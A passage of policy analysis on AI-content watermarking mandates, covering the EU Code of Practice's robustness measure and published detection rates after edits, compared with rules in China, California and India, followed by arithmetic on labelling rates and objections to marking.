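Measure 3.3 lists typical edits, including mirroring, cropping, rotation, pitch shifting, paraphrasing, translation cycles, printing and scanning a picture, and playing and re-recording a sound. Signatories promise that their marks and detectors will together "maintain intended performance levels" after such changes, "to the extent technically feasible".

The measure sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-match rate, so the provider decides what the intended level is. The list therefore doesn't guarantee that a paraphrased essay will still be traceable, though it could be read that way. Laboratory results also vary so widely that the same wording can't set the same requirement for every medium.

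| Edit named in Measure 3.3 | Stronger result | Weaker result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirroring, cropping and other spatial edits to pictures | SynthID-O: nearly 100% detected | StegaStamp: 25% detected |
| Pitch shifting | None of nine audio watermarks survived | None of nine survived |
| Playing and re-recording sound | Two of nine clearly readable at half a metre | None reliable at five metres |
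| Paraphrasing | SAMark: 78–93% detected | SynthID-Text: 24–44% detected |
| Translation cycles | SAMark: 82–88% detected | SynthID-Text: 13–53% detected |

The measure's requirements therefore depend mostly on what is "technically feasible". The European Commission defines this as what providers can implement with currently available technology, regardless of their resources. The state of the art means methods accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research.

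Under that definition, the measure could be fairly strict for images. A provider whose watermark disappeared when an image was mirrored would have trouble arguing that nothing better was possible, given SynthID-O's results.

The measure is much weaker for text. SAMark is a slow research method, so a provider could reasonably argue that it is not yet accepted practice and use SynthID-Text instead. The list also includes translation cycles but omits one-way translation, which reduced detection to the level of guessing.

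Signatories have to meet the requirements with all their marking methods combined, not with each one separately. But resizing or re-recording breaks or removes the signed metadata, so for most of the listed edits they have to rely on the watermark alone, even if it is weak.

The Code's glossary also defines the error rate as the chance that a detector misclassifies content as AI-made. Read literally, this covers only false matches, but edits mostly cause misses. A provider could therefore report an error rate of zero with a detector that never flags anything. Other parts of the Code require accurate detection of marked content, so the drafters evidently wanted both errors measured, but the definition should name them separately.

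The Code is even looser about deliberate attacks. Signatories assess how well their marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and choose for themselves which threats are plausible. The Code doesn't specify how much computing power the attacker has or how often the attacker may query the detector.

Until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories test against their own. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes the lack of common benchmarks and the uncertainty about how national authorities will assess compliance. A provider's choice of test can hide a serious failure. If it tests 30 edits and detects everything after 29 of them but nothing after mirroring, its average detection rate is still 96.7%.

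Publishing test results would make such gaps easier to spot. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that commented on the Code's second draft, argued that companies that gain a presumption of compliance owe the public some transparency in return. Under the final Code, authorities can request a signatory's documentation and access to its tools, but the testing measure doesn't require signatories to publish the results.

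### China, California and India

Other governments have adopted marking rules with different divisions of labour between AI companies and platforms.

| Jurisdiction | In force | Media | Marks | Duties of platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Audio, images, video, text | Signed metadata and watermark, under the Code | None under Article 50(2) for merely hosting |
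| China | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Visible labels and metadata | Check metadata and label content |
| California | 2 August 2026, with later phases | Images, video, audio | Hidden mark in the content or file | Detect and disclose provenance data from 2027 |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Audio, visual and audio-visual | Visible labels and permanent metadata | Detect, label and block |

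China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* encourage watermarks, but the only hidden mark they require is metadata. A platform that finds no metadata can still label an upload as possible or suspected AI content if the uploader declares it or the platform finds other traces. The measures prohibit maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so. The *Southern Metropolis Daily* test described earlier, in which cheap tools prevented platforms from labelling AI pictures, suggests that the ban has not stopped the sale of such tools.

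The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) does not cover text, the medium in which marks survive editing least well. According to the National Law Review, its main duties fall on providers whose systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users. These providers must also offer a free detection tool. The Act calls for a hidden mark that is extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, but like the EU rules, it does not define that standard.

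California's AB 853, a 2025 amendment, covers two things the European rules do not. From January 2027, it will require large platforms to look for provenance data. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, sites hosting generative systems may not distribute ones that fail to comply, and the civil penalty is $5,000 per violation.

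India gave companies ten days to prepare for its rules, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) observes. The rules require platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of it being flagged. Business Today (2026) reports that they also require permanent metadata. This is hard to achieve because a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, even if the government forbids platforms to strip it.

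### Informing people about ordinary copies

Marking works best when nobody is trying to hide where the content came from, because developers can train a watermark to survive a platform's routine processing. The evidence for images is good enough to support a legal duty, at least for common edits, but it is much weaker for audio and short texts.

Survival is only one step, because a platform also has to look for the mark and show the result. Suppose providers mark 80% of AI pictures, 90% of the marks survive, platforms check for 70% of the surviving marks, and they display 70% of what they find. Viewers then see a label on

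0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 35%

of AI pictures. A perfectly robust watermark would raise this to only 39%. If platforms checked for and displayed every surviving mark, it would rise to 72%. These rates are invented, but the result is close to the 33% that Indicator measured in its 2025 audit.

The EU has placed its duty on the step that matters less in this example. The European Commission interprets Article 50 as imposing no liability on a social network that only distributes other people's content, though it strongly encourages such networks to preserve marks and help users detect AI content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to manage risks such as disinformation, and reading the marks could help them do so. This requirement is less direct than the duties to check uploads in China and India.

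Machine-readable marks may also help only readers who already suspect a fake. The Act requires that people be informed at the latest on "first exposure". For these marks, the Commission takes this to mean the moment when a person decides to check the content and opens the detector, which someone who believes a fake has no reason to do.

Visible labels would help, but Article 50(4) requires them only from organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes or AI text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. People acting privately are also exempt, even when they post a deepfake on social media. In these cases the hidden mark may be the only sign of AI use.

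Labels can also give people a reason to remove marks. Uuk cites the researcher Walter Pasquarelli on evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. Sellers or influencers who would not otherwise edit a picture to evade detection may do so if the label reduces their views.

### Tracing deliberate misuse

People who use AI for fraud or propaganda have the strongest reason to remove a mark, and simple edits or rewriting will often be enough. The impossibility proofs suggest that better watermarks can make removal harder but can't prevent it. Detection rates measured on ordinary copies therefore overstate how often this group's content will be detected.

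A mark can still help investigators catch careless offenders. If a fraudulent advertisement carries an intact watermark with a very low false-match rate, they have good evidence that a particular company's system produced or processed it. They would still need to find the person responsible. The European Commission explains that marks under Article 50(2) are about how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark it. Uuk notes that Claude's mark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat.

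The absence of attribution is a legal choice as well as a technical constraint, since SynthID's 136 bits could hold a customer number. A rule meant to identify offenders would have to require identifiers in everyone's output, and offenders could remove theirs.

Forgery makes the evidence less certain. For example, a trivial AI edit can get a real photograph labelled as AI-made. The European Commission also warns against treating a label as a judgement on whether the content is legal.

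### Certifying that content is human-made

The most ambitious use of tracing is to infer that unmarked content is human-made. The California Legislature's analysis *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) predicts that the state's two laws together would allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". This classification would require almost all unmarked content to be human-made.

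Take 100 items, half of them AI-made. If providers mark 80% of the AI items, 40 carry a mark. If 60% of the marks survive, a detector finds 24. The other 76 items have no readable mark, and 26 of them are AI-made, which is 34%. In general, if a is the share of content that is AI-made, m the share of it that providers mark and s the share of marks that survive, then

P(AI-made | no mark) = a(1 − ms) / (1 − ams).

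The formula ignores false matches.

| AI share of all content | Marked | Marks that survive | AI share of unmarked content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 9% |
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 48% |

In the first row, a missing mark lowers the chance that an item is AI-made from 50% to 34%. That is some evidence, but far too weak for a certificate. Even a watermark that survived every edit would leave the chance at 17%, because a fifth of the AI items never had one. To bring the chance below 5%, providers would have to mark about 97% of AI content, and about 97% of those marks would have to survive editing.

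The last row is a rough guide to content that somebody has tried to disguise. If only 10% of marks survive, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. An average survival rate across all content would hide this, because it would combine leaked recordings, for which people may badly want proof of origin, with holiday pictures, for which they rarely need it.

Even full compliance with the EU rules would leave some AI-made content unmarked. Exempt translations, source code and very short texts can lawfully go unmarked, and content from before August 2026 may have no mark.

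Better evidence of human work has to come from a record made when the work is created, such as the signature a camera adds to a photo file, but an edit can strip that too. A service that sorts content would therefore need at least a third category, for items of unknown origin, and most of the internet would probably fall into it for years.

### Objections to marking mandates

Open-weight models are the hardest gap to close. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computer and switch off any marking that the surrounding software adds. The European Commission applies Article 50 to complete open-source systems but not to models released separately. It only encourages the developers of those models to build in marks. WITNESS objects that motivated disinformation actors "face zero friction" under this approach.

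It proposes that developers of base models add marks during training, that people who adapt the models preserve them where feasible, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute still apply marks. California's ban on distributing non-compliant systems already takes the last of these approaches. The ban should reduce casual use of unmarked systems, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded, and further training may weaken a mark built into a model.

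Even if open models produce a fifth of AI content, a mandate can still help people identify ordinary copies of the rest. Cooperation between companies may raise the marked share further. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's provenance work, which includes SynthID. A shared watermark would simplify detection, but an edit that defeated it would work on several companies' output.

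In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) argues that these tools may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. The arithmetic above supports a version of this worry, because people may treat a missing AI label as a sign of authenticity. A detector can reduce the risk by reporting only that it found no mark from the systems it covers. Providers could test whether readers understand that this result doesn't show the content is real, but the Code makes such tests with users optional.

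The privacy objection concerns signed metadata more than watermarks. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report on C2PA. A documentary filmmaker uses no AI, but her editing software attaches her account details to every file by default. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, unaware that it contains her name.

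European rules address part of this problem. A mark only needs to indicate that content is AI-made, and the Code encourages providers to keep any personal information in a separate field. Detection services must delete submitted content immediately, which matters because a record of who checked which file could expose a journalist. These safeguards apply to AI marking, but the filmmaker's problem came from the default settings of ordinary editing software.

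California's camera rules, which take effect in 2028, make that problem more pressing. The legislative analysis describes features that let users include provenance data, and AGORA's summary says that devices must embed it by default. The data need not name the owner, but the device and time could help someone identify a source. Robustness also conflicts with privacy. Metadata is easy to lose, which sometimes protects the person who made the file, but identifying information in a strong watermark would be hard for that person to remove.

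Marking can burden honest users too. Techdirt points out that non-native English speakers and some disabled people legitimately use AI to help them write, and that a simple AI label groups them with deceivers. The EU exempts grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and assistive tools that express a disabled person's own input. But the exemption doesn't cover rewrites that change a text's style, and non-native writers often need help with style.

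Restricting text detectors to experts offers limited protection, because educational institutions count as experts and could still flag a student who openly used a chatbot to improve an essay. It could help if detectors reported what proportion of the content is AI-made, which the Code allows but doesn't require. Schools would also need to treat a match as a reason to ask how the student used AI, since even a correct match doesn't show that the student broke a rule.

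### What a testable standard would specify

A useful standard would first set a single threshold and a maximum false-match rate at that threshold. Testers would then measure false matches and missed matches on new content, including unmarked files that had been through the same edits as the marked ones. For text, the unmarked set should include writing by non-native speakers and every language the provider supports. The permitted false-match rate should depend on how many detectors a service runs and how many files it checks.

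The samples have to be large enough to support the claimed error rate. If a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred edited copies without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below 1%. Showing a false-match rate below one in a million takes about three million unmarked files without a false match.

The standard would then list each edit with its strength and a minimum detection rate. It would specify how much of a picture the tester crops, or the length of a text before a named program paraphrases it. Results should appear separately for each edit and for common combinations, such as a crop followed by recompression. They could also include an average, but passing should depend on the weakest required result.

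A detector can be designed to give exactly the same result after a file is mirrored or rotated by a quarter turn, so a standard could require that these edits cause no extra misses when the file is otherwise unchanged. For crops, compression and paraphrase, the standard needs numerical limits on extra misses, based on what tested systems can achieve. It should not require text watermarks to survive translation until someone has shown that this is possible at an acceptable false-match rate.

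Tests against attackers need to state the attacker's assumed resources and knowledge, including how many times the attacker may query the detector and whether the attacker knows how it works. Independent testers should keep some edits secret, since a provider that knows the full list can train for it. They should also upload marked files to real platforms and record whether viewers see a correct label. Because this last test would measure platforms as well as providers, testers would have to trace any failure to the step that caused it.

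The AI Office could establish such a standard by endorsing common benchmarks, and it will review the Code at least every two years. Signatories must also give national authorities access to their marking and detection tools on request, so an authority could test the tools itself by mirroring, cropping and paraphrasing marked samples, without waiting for an agreed benchmark.
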